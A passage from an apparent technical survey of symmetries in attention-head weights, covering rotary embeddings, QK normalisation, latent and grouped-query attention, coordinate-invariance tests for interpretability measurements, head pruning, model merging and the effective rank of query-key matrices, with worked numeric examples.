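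A block of the form [[a, −c], [c, a]] is a rotation multiplied by a positive scale factor, √(a² + c²). The keys receive the same rotation and the inverse scale. Each plane has two free parameters, so the d_head/2 planes have d_head in total. For a head with d_head = 64, RoPE reduces the number of free parameters from 4,096 to 64. Reflections no longer leave the product unchanged, because they don't commute with rotations.

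*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) and *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) derive this same result using complex numbers. Yao and colleagues add that planes with equal frequencies can mix, so m such planes have 2m² free parameters instead of 2m. If a model leaves some coordinates unrotated, M can be any invertible matrix on those coordinates. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran and colleagues derive their RoPE result from a more general theorem about heads whose score matrix may differ for every pair of positions.

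*GaugeQuant* (2026) rotates weights to spread out unusually large values, which makes the weights easier to store at low precision. It rotates values and outputs but leaves queries and keys alone, on the grounds that their remaining freedom, one angle per plane, gives too few parameters to help much.

The running example has one plane. If the attending token is the first basis vector, (1, 0, 0), and the attended token is the second, (0, 1, 0), then the query is (1, 0) and the key is (1, 1), so the score at distance zero is 1. If the plane turns by 90 degrees per position and the key is three positions back, the key turns by −270 degrees relative to the query. This is the same as turning by 90 degrees, which takes the key to (−1, 1) and makes the score −1.

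With M = diag(10, 1), the query is (10, 0) and the key is (0.1, 1). The score at distance zero is still 1, but the 90-degree rotation takes the key to (−1, 0.1), and the score becomes −10. This M stretches one axis of the plane more than the other, so it does not commute with the rotation. The two versions of the head have the same W_QK but behave differently, so W_QK alone does not determine the scores in a rotary model.

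Rotary positions also make the key bias affect the attention pattern. Two of the bias terms become x_i^T W_Q^T R(t) b_K and b_Q^T R(t) b_K, which vary with t, so the softmax doesn't cancel them. They make the head favour some distances over others, whatever tokens are at those distances. An analyst can therefore drop b_K for GPT-2 but not for Pythia, which uses rotary positions.

### One matrix or a family of matrices

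One way to handle a rotary head is to analyse the matrix W_Q^T R(t) W_K for every relative position t. This requires no assumption about rank, and the coordinate changes that RoPE allows leave every matrix unchanged. The drawback is the number of matrices, each with its own singular directions. Bento samples distances of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the context length, which gives 13 matrices for a context of 4,096 tokens, and uses them to measure how strongly a head can respond to position. A sample this sparse can miss a strong response to one particular distance.

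The family has a simpler structure than its size suggests. Let P_p be the matrix that keeps only plane p, and let J_p be the matrix that keeps only plane p and turns it by 90 degrees. Then

W_Q^T R(t) W_K = Σ_p [cos(tθ_p) W_Q^T P_p W_K + sin(tθ_p) W_Q^T J_p W_K]

Each plane has two fixed matrices, so d_head matrices of rank at most 2 describe the head at every distance. In the example, the two entries for the chosen tokens are 1 and −1, so the score at an angle α is cos α − sin α. With M = diag(10, 1), the entries are 1 and −10. These matrices take little memory to store, but the singular directions of their weighted sum still change with t.

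In ACC++, a method for tracing what made a head attend to a particular token, Franco and colleagues instead keep one matrix per head and move the biases and rotations into the token vectors. An earlier version appended a constant to handle biases and used a separate matrix for each relative position, which they say made the code much more complicated.

Their construction uses the pseudo-inverse of W_Q, which is W_Q^+ = W_Q^T (W_Q W_Q^T)^−1. When W_Q has full rank, W_Q W_Q^+ = I, so multiplying W_Q^+ by any query gives a residual vector that produces that query. In the notation used here, the altered token vectors are

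x̂_i = W_Q^+ R(i) (W_Q x_i + b_Q)

ŷ_j = W_K^+ R(j) (W_K x_j + b_K)

and the exact score is x̂_i^T W_QK ŷ_j. For example, a query bias of (1, 0) in the running example corresponds to adding (0.5, 0, 0.5) to the attending token, because W_Q maps that vector to (1, 0). The query vector x̂_i is the shortest vector that W_Q maps to the head's actual query, so anything in x_i that W_Q ignores has already dropped out.

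This method needs only one SVD per head, but it requires W_Q and W_K to be full rank and well conditioned. The condition number is the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest nonzero one, and when it is high, the pseudo-inverse magnifies rounding errors. Franco and colleagues report condition numbers below 1,000, and usually much lower, for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. An analyst would have to check them again for another model.

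Another drawback for rotary models is that the altered vectors depend on the absolute positions i and j, although the score depends only on the distance between them. Moving both tokens the same distance along the text can therefore change how much each singular direction of W_QK contributes to the score. In the running example, with the query at position 4 and the key at position 0, the two singular directions contribute 1.33 and −0.33 to a score of 1. Moving both tokens one position further changes the contributions to 0 and 1, while the score stays at 1.

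The plane in the example rotates quickly, and directions that rely on slower planes would shift much less over a short text. Still, a singular direction of W_QK in a rotary model has no fixed meaning in terms of what earlier components wrote to the residual stream. The singular directions of W_Q^T R(t) W_K don't have this problem, because that matrix multiplies the residual vectors themselves and depends only on t. The problem also doesn't arise in models without rotary positions, such as GPT-2, where the only alteration to the vectors is a constant shift from each bias.

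### Shared keys

In grouped-query attention, several heads have their own queries but share keys and values, which reduces how much a model must store while generating text. Each query head h still has its own product, (W_Q^h)^T W_K, with the group's shared W_K. All these products depend on the attended token through the same d_head directions, so a close match between the key-side subspaces of two heads in a group is not evidence of what those heads learned.

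If each query head used its own matrix M_h, the group's key matrix would have to equal M_h^−T W_K for every h. When W_K has full rank, this is possible only if all the M_h are equal. The group therefore has one M and, for the same reason, one N for values and outputs. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that there is no other continuous freedom when the matrices have full rank and the heads have distinct query-key products.

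In a rotary model, the shared M must also commute with every R(t). *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* counts G × d_head free query-key parameters for a rotary layer with G key groups, compared with H × d_head² for a layer with H plain heads. With 32 query heads, 8 key groups and d_head = 128, the count would be 1,024 instead of 524,288.

When heads share keys, changing one head's query coordinates to suit a measurement also changes the keys that the other heads in its group use, so the analyst must transform all of the group's query matrices together. Working with the products (W_Q^h)^T W_K, or with the families (W_Q^h)^T R(t) W_K in rotary models, avoids this problem.

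### Normalised queries and keys

Some models normalise the queries and keys themselves to stop attention scores from growing too large during training. In the usual form the head divides each query and key by its root mean square and multiplies the entries by learned gains γ_q and γ_k. Leaving rotations aside, and ignoring the small constant in the normalisation, the score is

s_ij = d_head · q_i^T Γ k_j / (‖q_i‖ ‖k_j‖)

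where q_i and k_j are the vectors before normalisation, and Γ is the diagonal matrix whose entries are the products of the matching gains. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QK-Normed MLA*, use the same separation into fixed gains and one number per token on each side. The matrix in the numerator is W_Q^T Γ W_K, so an analyst can fold the gains into the product, but not the lengths.

With normalisation, the product of the query and key matrices no longer determines the scores, because they also depend on the lengths of the queries and keys. The squared length of a query is x_i^T W_Q^T W_Q x_i, which depends on W_Q alone. In the running example, the query (1, 2) and the key (2, 1) have a dot product of 4 and lengths of √5 each, so with all gains equal to 1 the normalised score is 1.6. Applying M = diag(10, 1) leaves the dot product at 4 but raises the product of the lengths from 5 to 10.4,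 so the score falls to 0.77.

To find what freedom survives, suppose that A multiplies the queries and B multiplies the keys, while the gains stay fixed and none is zero. The scores stay the same for all queries q and keys k only if

(Aq)^T Γ (Bk) / (‖Aq‖ ‖Bk‖) = q^T Γ k / (‖q‖ ‖k‖)

1. For a fixed k, both sides must be zero for the same queries q. The vectors A^T Γ B k and Γk must therefore lie on the same line. This can hold for every k only if A^T Γ B = cΓ for a single number c.
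2. Substituting this back leaves (‖Aq‖/‖q‖)(‖Bk‖/‖k‖) = c for all q and k. A must then stretch every query by the same factor a, and B must stretch every key by the same factor b, with ab = c.
3. So A = aU and B = bV, where U and V are orthogonal and U^T Γ V = Γ.

Normalisation removes the factors a and b, so they can independently take any positive values. The gains determine which U and V are allowed. If the entries of Γ are all equal, U and V can be any rotation or reflection, as long as they are the same. If the entries all differ in size, U and V can only flip the signs of individual coordinates, and must flip the same ones. Learned gains will normally differ, so each head has two free scale factors but cannot be continuously rotated.

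Position 2's query and key are both (1, 2), and with gains Γ = diag(4, 1) its score against itself is 3.2. Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees gives (−2, 1) and raises the score to 6.8. With equal gains, the rotation would not change the score.

Without rotary positions, only the product of each query gain and its matching key gain matters, so multiplying one by a number and dividing the other by the same number has no effect. Han and colleagues note that common implementations share the gains across heads, so such a change applies to every head at once. If a model rotates queries and keys after normalising them, the matrix in the numerator becomes W_Q^T diag(γ_q) R(t) diag(γ_k) W_K, and the two sets of gains no longer combine into single products. With positive gains and distinct frequencies, a plane can still be rotated freely only if its two query gains are equal and its two key gains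 are equal. Otherwise, the only change it allows is a flip of sign.

Normalisation also changes what a head can read from the residual stream. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) proves that, for bias-free projections and without the small constant, rescaling a token's vector has no effect on its query, and learned gains cannot restore the information about the vector's size. With the constant included, the score's sensitivity to the vector's size falls as the inverse cube of that size. The factor n_i from layer normalisation therefore drops out of the score and is replaced by a factor that depends on the head's own weights.

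*SwiftQK* (2026) distinguishes headwise normalisation, which treats each head separately, from layerwise normalisation, and reports that recent open language model series use the layerwise form. This form computes one root mean square over the queries of all heads in the layer and another over their keys. The free scale factors then apply to the whole layer rather than to each head, because enlarging one head's queries would shrink the normalised queries of the others.

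QK-Clip, which Han and colleagues trace to the Kimi team's 2025 work, limits large scores by scaling down the query and key weights during training when the largest score passes a threshold. It does not normalise the queries or keys, so the formulas for heads without query-key normalisation still apply to the trained model.

### Latent attention

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, makes practical use of the fact that query and key matrices can be multiplied together. The model first compresses each residual vector to a shorter latent vector, c_j = W_D x_j. Each head then computes its key from this vector with a matrix of its own, W_U. Leaving rotary positions aside, the score is

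s_ij = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_U c_j) = (W_U^T W_Q x_i)^T c_j

With the second form, the model never computes the key. During text generation it stores only c_j for each past token, applies W_U^T to the current query, and takes the dot product in the latent space. Engineers call this absorbing the key matrix into the query side, and it merges the first two factors of W_QK = W_Q^T W_U W_D. It saves memory because all the heads use the same stored c_j.

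Han and colleagues tested a layer with the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3, where the latent vector has 512 entries and each head's unrotated key has 128. Storing the full unrotated keys for 16 heads would take 2,048 numbers per token, compared with 512 for the latent vector.

Absorption doesn't change W_QK, so an analyst can compute W_QK from the three matrices. Each head keeps its own M between W_Q and W_U. If the model does not normalise c_j, an invertible matrix L can also multiply W_D, provided that L^−1 multiplies on the right every W_U and any value matrices that read the same latent vector. The coordinates of c_j are then as arbitrary as head coordinates. The key sides of all the heads' products lie within the 512 directions that W_D reads.

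RoPE would prevent this absorption, because R(t) would stand between W_Q^T and W_U and change with every distance. Latent attention therefore divides each query and key into a content part without rotation and a smaller rotary part. The score is the sum of two terms:

s_ij = x_i^T W_Qc^T W_U W_D x_j + x_i^T W_Qr^T R(t) W_Kr x_j

Here W_Qc and W_Qr produce the two parts of the query, and W_Kr produces the rotary key, which the model stores directly and the heads share. In the layer that Han and colleagues tested, the rotary part has 64 entries. A single fixed matrix again represents the content part exactly, and M can be any invertible 128-by-128 matrix for each head. The rotary part needs a family of matrices, and for each plane, all the heads that share the rotary key must use the same rotation and scale.

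Query-key normalisation divides each key by its root mean square, but it can be combined with absorption without keeping the full key. Han and colleagues compute the key once, when its token arrives, and store only the inverse of its root mean square. The model folds the gains into the query side and multiplies each content score by the stored inverse. The scores are the same as with explicit normalisation apart from rounding. With 8 key groups and 512 latent entries, the stored inverses add 1.56% to the latent storage. In their benchmark, generation took between 0.95% and 1.87% longer per layer.

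## Checking whether a measurement depends on arbitrary head coordinates

Researchers often study a head by measuring the lengths of its queries and keys, the angles between them and the directions in which they vary most. Some of these measurements depend on the head's coordinates, which can change without changing the model's function.

In the running example (without rotary positions), the first two basis vectors, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), have the keys (2, 0) and (1, 1). The cosine between these keys is 0.71, which suggests that the head treats the two tokens fairly similarly. With M = diag(10, 1), the keys become (0.2, 0) and (0.1, 1), and the cosine falls to 0.10. Every score stays the same, so the head still treats the two tokens exactly as before.

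### A test with random coordinates

An analyst can test any measurement by rewriting the head in other coordinates:

1. Choose a random M that the architecture allows. In a plain head, this can be any invertible matrix. Rotary positions limit M to a rotation and a scale factor in each plane, and heads that share keys must also share M.
2. Replace W_Q with M W_Q and W_K with M^−T W_K, and transform any biases in the same way.
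3. Run both versions of the model on the same texts and check that the outputs agree apart from rounding.
4. Recompute the measurement. If it moves by more than rounding can explain, it is not a fact about the model's function.

The third step guards against mistakes in the first two. *Same Function, Different Gradients* applies a similar procedure to measurements based on gradients. It treats a test as invalid if the outputs differ, because a difference in the measurement could then come from a change in the function. Rounding can still change the outputs slightly. In one layer of GPT-2-large, it changed the most likely next token in 0.0492% of cases.

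An M that stretches some directions far more than others magnifies rounding errors. One way to avoid this is to build M as the product of a random rotation, a diagonal matrix with entries between 0.5 and 2, and another random rotation. This M is generally not a rotation, but it stretches no direction more than four times as much as any other.

For a number such as a cosine, one random M is usually enough, because a number that depends on M will almost never stay exactly the same by chance. Checking a ranking or a yes-or-no decision requires several choices of M, some far from the identity, because the underlying numbers can change without changing the result.

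Running the test with different kinds of M shows which coordinate changes affect a measurement. A rotation by 90 degrees takes the two keys above to (0, 2) and (−1, 1). Their lengths and their cosine stay the same, but the first token's key now lies along the second coordinate, so the claim that the first key coordinate detects this token no longer holds. Multiplying the queries by a positive number c and dividing the keys by c changes the lengths but not the cosine. The cosine changes only when M stretches some directions more than others.

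| Measurement in a plain head | M is a rotation | M is a positive number c | M is any invertible matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | same | same | same |
| W_QK, its rank and its singular values | same | same | same |
| Residual-stream subspaces that W_Q and W_K read | same | same | same |
| Exact rank of a set of keys | same | same | same |
| Cosine between two keys | same | same | changes |
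| Effective rank of a set of keys | same | same | changes |
| Share of variance along the keys' leading principal component | same | same | changes |
| Lengths of queries and keys | same | changes | changes |
| Singular values of W_Q or W_K alone | same | changes | changes |
| A single coordinate of a query or key | changes | changes | changes |
| Cosine between a key in one head and a key in another | changes | same | changes |

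The residual-stream subspaces stay the same because the rows of M W_Q are combinations of the rows of W_Q. In the example, W_Q sends (1, 0, −1) to zero, and so does M W_Q for every M. The measurement in the last row of the table is not invariant even under rotations, because each head has its own M.

The leading principal component is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. The keys of the three basis vectors lie at −1.20, 0.16 and 1.04 along this direction. After M = diag(10, 1), they lie at −0.67, 0.33 and 0.34. A plot would show three separate tokens before the change and two of them close together afterwards, although the head's attention stays the same.

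The test can also cover the key bias in heads without rotary positions, where that bias has no effect on attention. In the example, adding a key bias of (5, 0) raises the cosine between the first two keys from 0.71 to 0.99. Subtracting the mean key before computing the cosine removes the dependence on the bias but not on M.

### Key similarity as a guide to attention

Yao and colleagues apply these invariances to the hypothesis that language models represent concepts linearly, for example as directions. They argue that such a claim is incomplete until researchers specify which changes to a representation only change how it is described. Researchers can choose to ignore more differences than the architecture requires, but not fewer. If rewriting the weights leaves the function unchanged, a claim about the function has to hold both before and after the rewriting.

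M has no effect on the residual stream, so researchers can still measure angles there. But no fixed inner product between two queries or between two keys gives the same result in all head coordinates. An inner product is a rule, such as the dot product, that assigns a number to two vectors and is linear in each. Multiplying every key by c therefore multiplies the inner product of any two keys by c², so it can stay the same for every c only if it is zero.

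Yao and colleagues apply the argument to a method for limiting the KV cache, the model's store of past keys and values, which grows with the text. *KeyDiff* (Park, Jones and colleagues, 2025) proposes this method, which deletes the tokens whose keys most resemble the others. It averages all the stored keys of a head, computes the cosine between each key and this average, and keeps the keys with the lowest cosines.

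They based the rule on an observation in two heads of Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct, where keys unlike the rest received more attention whatever the query. They also offer a geometric explanation. Let α be the cosine between a query and the mean key, and β the cosine between the same query and one particular key. If α is negative and β is positive, the cosine between that key and the mean key is at most

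1 − (β − α)²/2

When a query points away from the mean key, any key close to the query must also point away from the mean. The signs of α and β are the same in all coordinates because they are the signs of dot products between queries and keys. The sizes of α and β change with the coordinates, so the strength of the bound depends on M.

The rule works well in practice. On LongBench, a set of tasks with long texts, Park and colleagues report that two Llama models lost at most 1.5% in accuracy with a cache of 6,144 tokens and at most 0.04% with a cache of 8,192. With a cache of only 2,048 tokens, Llama 3.1-8B scored 96.0 on a passage-retrieval task using the rule and 51.5 using SnapKV, which ranks tokens by attention. The model scored 99.5 with its full cache.

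Yao and colleagues don't dispute these results, but they object that the cosines and principal components used to explain them are not properties of the function the model computes. Two versions of the same model could also delete different tokens. In the running example, the keys of the three basis vectors have cosines of 0.83, 0.98 and 0.55 with their mean, so a cache that keeps only the token with the lowest cosine would keep the third. After applying M = diag(10, 1), the cosines are 0.15, 1.00 and 0.99, and the cache would keep the first.

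The models that Park and colleagues tested use rotary positions, which allow fewer choices of M, but key cosines still fail the test because each plane can be rescaled separately. Suppose a head has two planes and the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0), whose cosine is 0. Tripling every key's part in the first plane and dividing every query's part in that plane by three leaves the query-key products unchanged but raises the cosine to 0.8.

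### A distance between keys that passes the test

To replace the cosine, Yao and colleagues start from the effect that a key has on scores. Substituting the key k_2 for k_1 changes the score of a query q by q^T(k_2 − k_1). Squaring this change and averaging over the queries that the head produces gives

d(k_1, k_2)² = (k_1 − k_2)^T Ω (k_1 − k_2)

where Ω is the average of q q^T, called the second moment of the queries. A change of coordinates turns Ω into M Ω M^T and the difference between the keys into M^−T(k_1 − k_2). The M's cancel, so d stays the same. Adding a fixed vector to every key doesn't affect d either, because it drops out of the difference.

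If the attending tokens in the example are the three basis vectors, the queries are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 0), and Ω = diag(0.67, 1.33). The first two keys differ by (1, −1), so d² = 0.67 + 1.33 = 2. After M = diag(10, 1), Ω is diag(66.7, 1.33) and the keys differ by (0.1, −1), so d² is still 2. It can also be calculated directly from the three queries' scores, which are 2, 0 and 2 against the first key and 1, 2 and 1 against the second. The mean squared difference is (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2.

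When Ω is a multiple of the identity, d is proportional to the ordinary distance between keys. If the keys also have equal lengths, ranking pairs of keys from smallest to largest d gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest cosine. The original rule is therefore close to the new one in coordinates where the queries vary equally in all directions.

Yao and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear whether deleting tokens by this distance would preserve accuracy as well as KeyDiff does. Computing the distance also requires a sample of queries, while KeyDiff needs only the keys. The queries that matter most for deletion are those of tokens the model has not yet read. Two tokens separated by a small distance would attract nearly the same attention, but their values could still differ.

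### The geometry of one trained model

One objection to this argument is that training produces a single set of weights, whose keys have particular lengths and angles. Yao and colleagues accept this but reply that such geometry is a fact about those weights and the procedure that produced them, not about the function. To attribute the geometry to anything more general than one training run, researchers have to show that it recurs across random seeds and runs, which Yao and colleagues say they rarely do.

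Training may make head coordinates less arbitrary. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that weight decay pulls heads towards W_Q W_Q^T = W_K W_K^T, which leaves only rotations free. In a fully balanced head without biases, W_QK would therefore determine the cosines between keys. *Same Function, Different Gradients* reports that scale factors between 0.837 and 1.077 would equalise the norms of paired weight matrices in eight public models. The overall sizes of these matrices are nearly balanced, but equal norms are a much weaker condition than W_Q W_Q^T = W_K W_K^T.

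An analyst can also move a head into balanced coordinates before measuring anything. In these coordinates, which come from the SVD of W_QK, the key of x is (√σ_1 (v_1 · x), √σ_2 (v_2 · x), …). The cosine between the first two keys of the example is then 0.46, regardless of M. Other conventions also remove the dependence on M but can give a different value. In coordinates where Ω is the identity for the three queries above, the same cosine is 0.58. The analyst therefore still needs a reason to prefer one convention.

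Head coordinates matter during training. Shirodkar explains that Adam, a widely used optimiser, scales each weight's step by that weight's own gradient history. Rotating a head mixes its weights without changing the function it computes, but Adam then takes a different step. Regularities in the coordinates of trained heads may therefore reflect the optimiser.

### Rescaled heads and gradient rankings

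A gradient measures how quickly the model's loss changes as a weight changes. Engineers sometimes remove the heads with the smallest gradients to reduce the compute a model needs, assuming these heads matter least. *Same Function, Different Gradients* tests this practice with the simplest change of coordinates, which multiplies a head's W_Q by c and divides its W_K by c.

The change divides the query gradient by c and multiplies the key gradient by c. If g_Q and g_K were their original sizes, the squared size of the two together is now

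g_Q²/c² + c² g_K²

A large enough c makes this number arbitrarily large. Each head has its own c, so if no gradient is zero, we can choose the values of c to rank the heads in any order without changing any predictions.

The study ran 66 tests on individual layers of text classifiers. In the median test, only one of the three heads with the largest gradients remained in the top three after rescaling. Ranking heads by how much removing each one changed the model's output gave the same top three before and after rescaling in all 66 tests.

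In 14 further tests, the study rescaled heads in every layer and removed the 15% with the smallest gradients. The largest effect occurred in an ELECTRA model trained to classify sentence sentiment. The original and rescaled versions made identical predictions before pruning, and each then lost 22 heads, four of which differed. Choosing heads in the coordinates produced by training left accuracy at 50.92%, while choosing them after rescaling left it at 94.84%.

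This was the most extreme case, and the scale factors were chosen for the study. Across 324 tests on another model, DistilBERT, the average overlap between the top three heads was 0.787 after mild rescaling and 0.512 after strong rescaling.

Balancing the norms of paired matrices before computing gradients led to identical pruning choices in all 14 tests. The study notes that these choices can still harm accuracy, because a criterion that gives the same result in different coordinates isn't necessarily useful. It also proposes multiplying the size of each weight matrix by the size of its gradient, which cancels the scaling factor c. A general matrix M would usually still change this product, so a measure that passes a test with scalars may fail one with arbitrary matrices. For that case, the study derives a separate score that stays the same under every invertible M.

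### Aligning heads before averaging models

Engineers sometimes merge two models by averaging their weights. Differences in head coordinates can spoil the result even if the models compute the same function. Suppose one version of the running example has its queries and keys rotated by an angle θ relative to the other. Averaging the two query matrices and the two key matrices gives a head whose scores are the original ones multiplied by (1 + cos θ)/2. The scores are halved at 90 degrees and all zero at 180 degrees, where the merged head attends equally to every unmasked token.

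Averaging the two query-key matrices would avoid this problem, but the average of two rank-64 matrices can have rank 128, too high for one head with d_head = 64. Although the products are enough to compare two heads, merging the heads requires a choice of coordinates.

*Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* gives a formula for the best rotation. Leaving biases aside, the aim is to find the R that minimises

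‖R W_Q − W_Q'‖² + ‖R W_K − W_K'‖²

where the primes mark the second model. A rotation doesn't change the norms of W_Q and W_K, so only the cross terms depend on R. They are smallest when R = U V^T, where U S V^T is the SVD of W_Q' W_Q^T + W_K' W_K^T. If the second head is a rotated copy of the first, the formula recovers the rotation exactly. A further step can rescale the queries and keys by a single number, but the study found this number usually close to 1.

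The study fine-tuned copies of pretrained language models on different datasets and then averaged them. Alignment raised DeBERTa's score at recognising names in unfamiliar text from 10.80 to 23.30, but RoBERTa's only from 26.86 to 26.87. Fine-tuned copies begin with the same head coordinates, so there may have been little to correct. For two separately pretrained image models, alignment raised the accuracy of the plain average from 7.60% to 10.22% on a ten-class task, where guessing gives about 10%.

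Aligning models trained from different random starting points takes more than rotating each head. Theus and colleagues measured the loss barrier, the largest amount by which the loss along the straight path between two models' weights exceeds a linear interpolation of the two models' losses. For two small GPT-2-style models, the barrier was 4.35 without alignment. Aligning heads, MLP neurons and the residual stream by comparing weights reduced it to 1.57, and refining the alignment by gradient descent on the loss of the interpolated models reduced it to 0.41.

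Li and Shen also learned an M and an N for each head, but transformed both models instead of one. For the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, this lowered the barrier from 6.28 without alignment to 0.18, compared with 0.39 for the learned method of Theus and colleagues. For the billion-parameter version, it lowered the barrier from 4.60 to 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the earlier method. Aligning the models by comparing weights alone hardly lowered the barrier at either size. The barrier stayed low for Pythia at 6.9 billion parameters but was much higher for OLMo-7B.

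Li and Shen removed the transformations one at a time to see which mattered. Without M, the barrier for an image model rose from 0.82 to 0.97, while the barrier for the smaller Pythia model stayed at 0.18. Without N, the Pythia barrier doubled to 0.37. So in this language model, most of the benefit of aligning head coordinates came from aligning the values and outputs. This may be partly because Pythia's rotary positions restrict M but not N.

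### Rotations of the residual stream

Rotating the whole residual stream by G is a separate change of coordinates from M. M multiplies W_Q and W_K on the left and cancels in their product, but G acts on the right, so the product becomes G W_QK G^T.

The test for head coordinates also works for G. An analyst can rotate the residual stream of a model with folded gains and repeat the measurement. The singular values of W_QK stay the same, but a claim that a head reads one particular residual coordinate fails the test because it depends on the choice of coordinates. Li and Shen note that the stream can also be multiplied by a single positive number, which the next normalisation removes, so absolute lengths in the stream have no fixed meaning either.

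Singular directions remain useful within one model because G rotates them together with the residual vectors. If u is a singular direction and x is a residual vector, the dot product of Gu and Gx equals the dot product of u and x. An analyst can therefore compare a head's singular directions with embeddings or with the outputs of earlier heads.

The same comparison between separately trained models is meaningless without an estimate of G. Theus and colleagues found that the rotations aligning their models had angles spread roughly evenly around the circle, so the models had not settled on common axes. When they replaced these rotations with reorderings of the coordinates, the barrier between their GPT-2-style models rose from 0.41 to 1.58.

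### The inner product behind an SVD

The SVD of W_QK also depends on the inner product used for the residual stream, which determines which directions are perpendicular and which vectors have length 1. If an invertible matrix A transformed the residual vectors, replacing W_QK with A^−T W_QK A^−1 would preserve every score, but an A that stretches some directions would generally change the singular values.

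Normalisation rules out most such changes for the model as a whole, because uneven stretches, unlike rotations, don't preserve a vector's root mean square. The ordinary dot product is therefore a natural choice of inner product in a model with normalisation and folded gains, and the singular values are the same in every allowed version of the weights. A model without normalisation has no preferred inner product of this kind.

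Even the natural choice treats all directions in the residual stream as equally important, but real inputs vary more in some directions than in others. In the running example, the leading singular direction on the query side is (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), and the singular values are 3.46 and 2.45. Suppose the third entry of attended vectors typically varies ten times as much as the other two. Measuring each entry in units of its typical variation multiplies the third column of W_QK by ten. The leading query-side direction is then almost exactly (0, 1, 0), and the singular values are 20.1 and 3.2.

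The ordinary SVD finds the directions to which the head responds most strongly per unit of length. An SVD weighted by the variation of the inputs finds the directions that contribute most to score differences on those inputs. The two can give considerably different effective ranks for the same head, so reporting a rank requires specifying the inner product used.

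## Measuring the rank of a head and the subspaces it uses

A head's W_QK has rank at most d_head, which in GPT-2 small is 64 out of a possible 768, so the head's attention scores depend on only part of each residual vector. Any residual vector is the sum of a part inside the row space of W_Q (all the weighted sums of its rows) and a part perpendicular to every row. W_Q sends the perpendicular part to zero, so it has no effect on the query. Likewise, an attended token's key depends only on the part of its residual vector inside the row space of W_K, which is generally a different subspace.

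In the running example, W_Q maps multiples of (1, 0, −1) to zero, and W_K maps multiples of (1, −2, 2) to zero. Adding (1, 0, −1) to a residual vector therefore leaves its query unchanged but changes its key by (2, −1). The vector x_1 = (1, 0, 1) lies in the query-side subspace. Its component in the key-side subspace is (0.67, 0.67, 0.33), which has half of the vector's squared length.

The head writes its output into the column space of W_O. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* describes each head by the row spaces of W_Q, W_K and W_V and the column space of W_O. The architecture doesn't force these four subspaces to coincide, so a head can write in directions that don't affect its own queries and keys.

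Rotary position embeddings don't enlarge the subspaces that a head reads. As *SVD-Attention* points out, the rotation R(t) sits between W_Q^T and W_K, so W_Q^T R(t) W_K has rank at most d_head and reads from the same two subspaces at every distance t.

### Computing the singular values in factored form

An analyst can find the singular values without building the large matrix. Their squares are the nonzero eigenvalues of

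W_QK W_QK^T = W_Q^T W_K W_K^T W_Q

Moving a factor from the back of a product to the front leaves the nonzero eigenvalues unchanged. Moving W_Q gives

(W_Q W_Q^T)(W_K W_K^T)

which has only d_head rows and columns. In the running example, this is diag(2, 4) times [[5, 1], [1, 2]], or [[10, 2], [4, 8]]. The eigenvalues add up to 18 (the trace) and multiply to 72 (the determinant), so they are 12 and 6. Their square roots, 3.46 and 2.45, are the singular values.

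Squaring loses precision. In single-precision arithmetic, a singular value below about 1/3,000 of the largest disappears into rounding error. Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, avoids this with a QR factorisation, which splits a matrix into perpendicular columns of length 1 and a small triangular matrix. Writing W_Q^T = B_1 T_1 and W_K^T = B_2 T_2 gives

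W_QK = B_1 (T_1 T_2^T) B_2^T

The SVD of the small matrix T_1 T_2^T gives the singular values. Multiplying its left singular vectors by B_1 and its right singular vectors by B_2 gives the directions in the residual stream. For a rotary head, the small matrix becomes T_1 R(t) T_2^T, so the same two factorisations work for every distance t. In real models, the analyst should fold the normalisation gains into W_Q and W_K before factorising them.

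### Two measures of effective rank

Trained heads have few singular values that are exactly zero, so an analyst usually needs to know how many are large enough to matter. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) sets a threshold τ and takes the smallest r for which

(σ_1² + … + σ_r²) / (the sum of all the squared singular values) ≥ τ

In the running example, the leading direction accounts for 12/18, or 67%, of the total. The effective rank is therefore 1 at a 60% threshold and 2 at a 90% threshold.

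Kobayashi and colleagues add up the singular values without squaring them, count how many of the largest are needed to reach 95% of the total, and report that count as a fraction of the number of singular values. Squaring gives large values more weight, so the unsquared version never gives a lower count at the same threshold. In the example, the leading direction has 59% of the unsquared total, so a 60% threshold gives a count of 2 instead of the 1 found with squaring.

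A measure based on entropy needs no threshold. It divides each singular value by their sum to get shares p_k, and then computes

exp(−Σ_k p_k log p_k)

In the example the result is 1.97, just below the maximum of 2.

The effective rank reported for a group of matrices can depend on whether the spectra or the ranks are averaged. For example, the spectra (10, 0) and (1, 1) have entropy-based ranks of 1 and 2, which average 1.5, but their mean spectrum has a rank of 1.33. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), which measures the residual stream in models with head sizes from 128 to 512, averages the spectra first and then computes one effective rank.

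### Why real text gives a lower rank than the weights

Lee compared the singular values of W_QK with those of the scores that heads compute on real text. The study ran five language models on 256-token passages by Dickens, Darwin, Shakespeare and Adam Smith and from the King James Bible. For each head, it arranged the scores in a 256-by-256 matrix and subtracted each row's mean, which the softmax ignores. The table gives the number of components that reach each share of the squared total in the median head:

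| Model | d_head | W_QK: 80%, 90%, 95%, 99% | Scores: 80%, 90%, 95%, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 64 | 40, 49, 55, 61 | 2, 2, 4, 18 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 29, 38, 44, 54 | 5, 8, 13, 23 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 57, 75, 88, 107 | 5, 11, 18, 39 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 53, 70, 83, 104 | 5, 11, 17, 40 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 50, 66, 80, 102 | 5, 10, 17, 38 |

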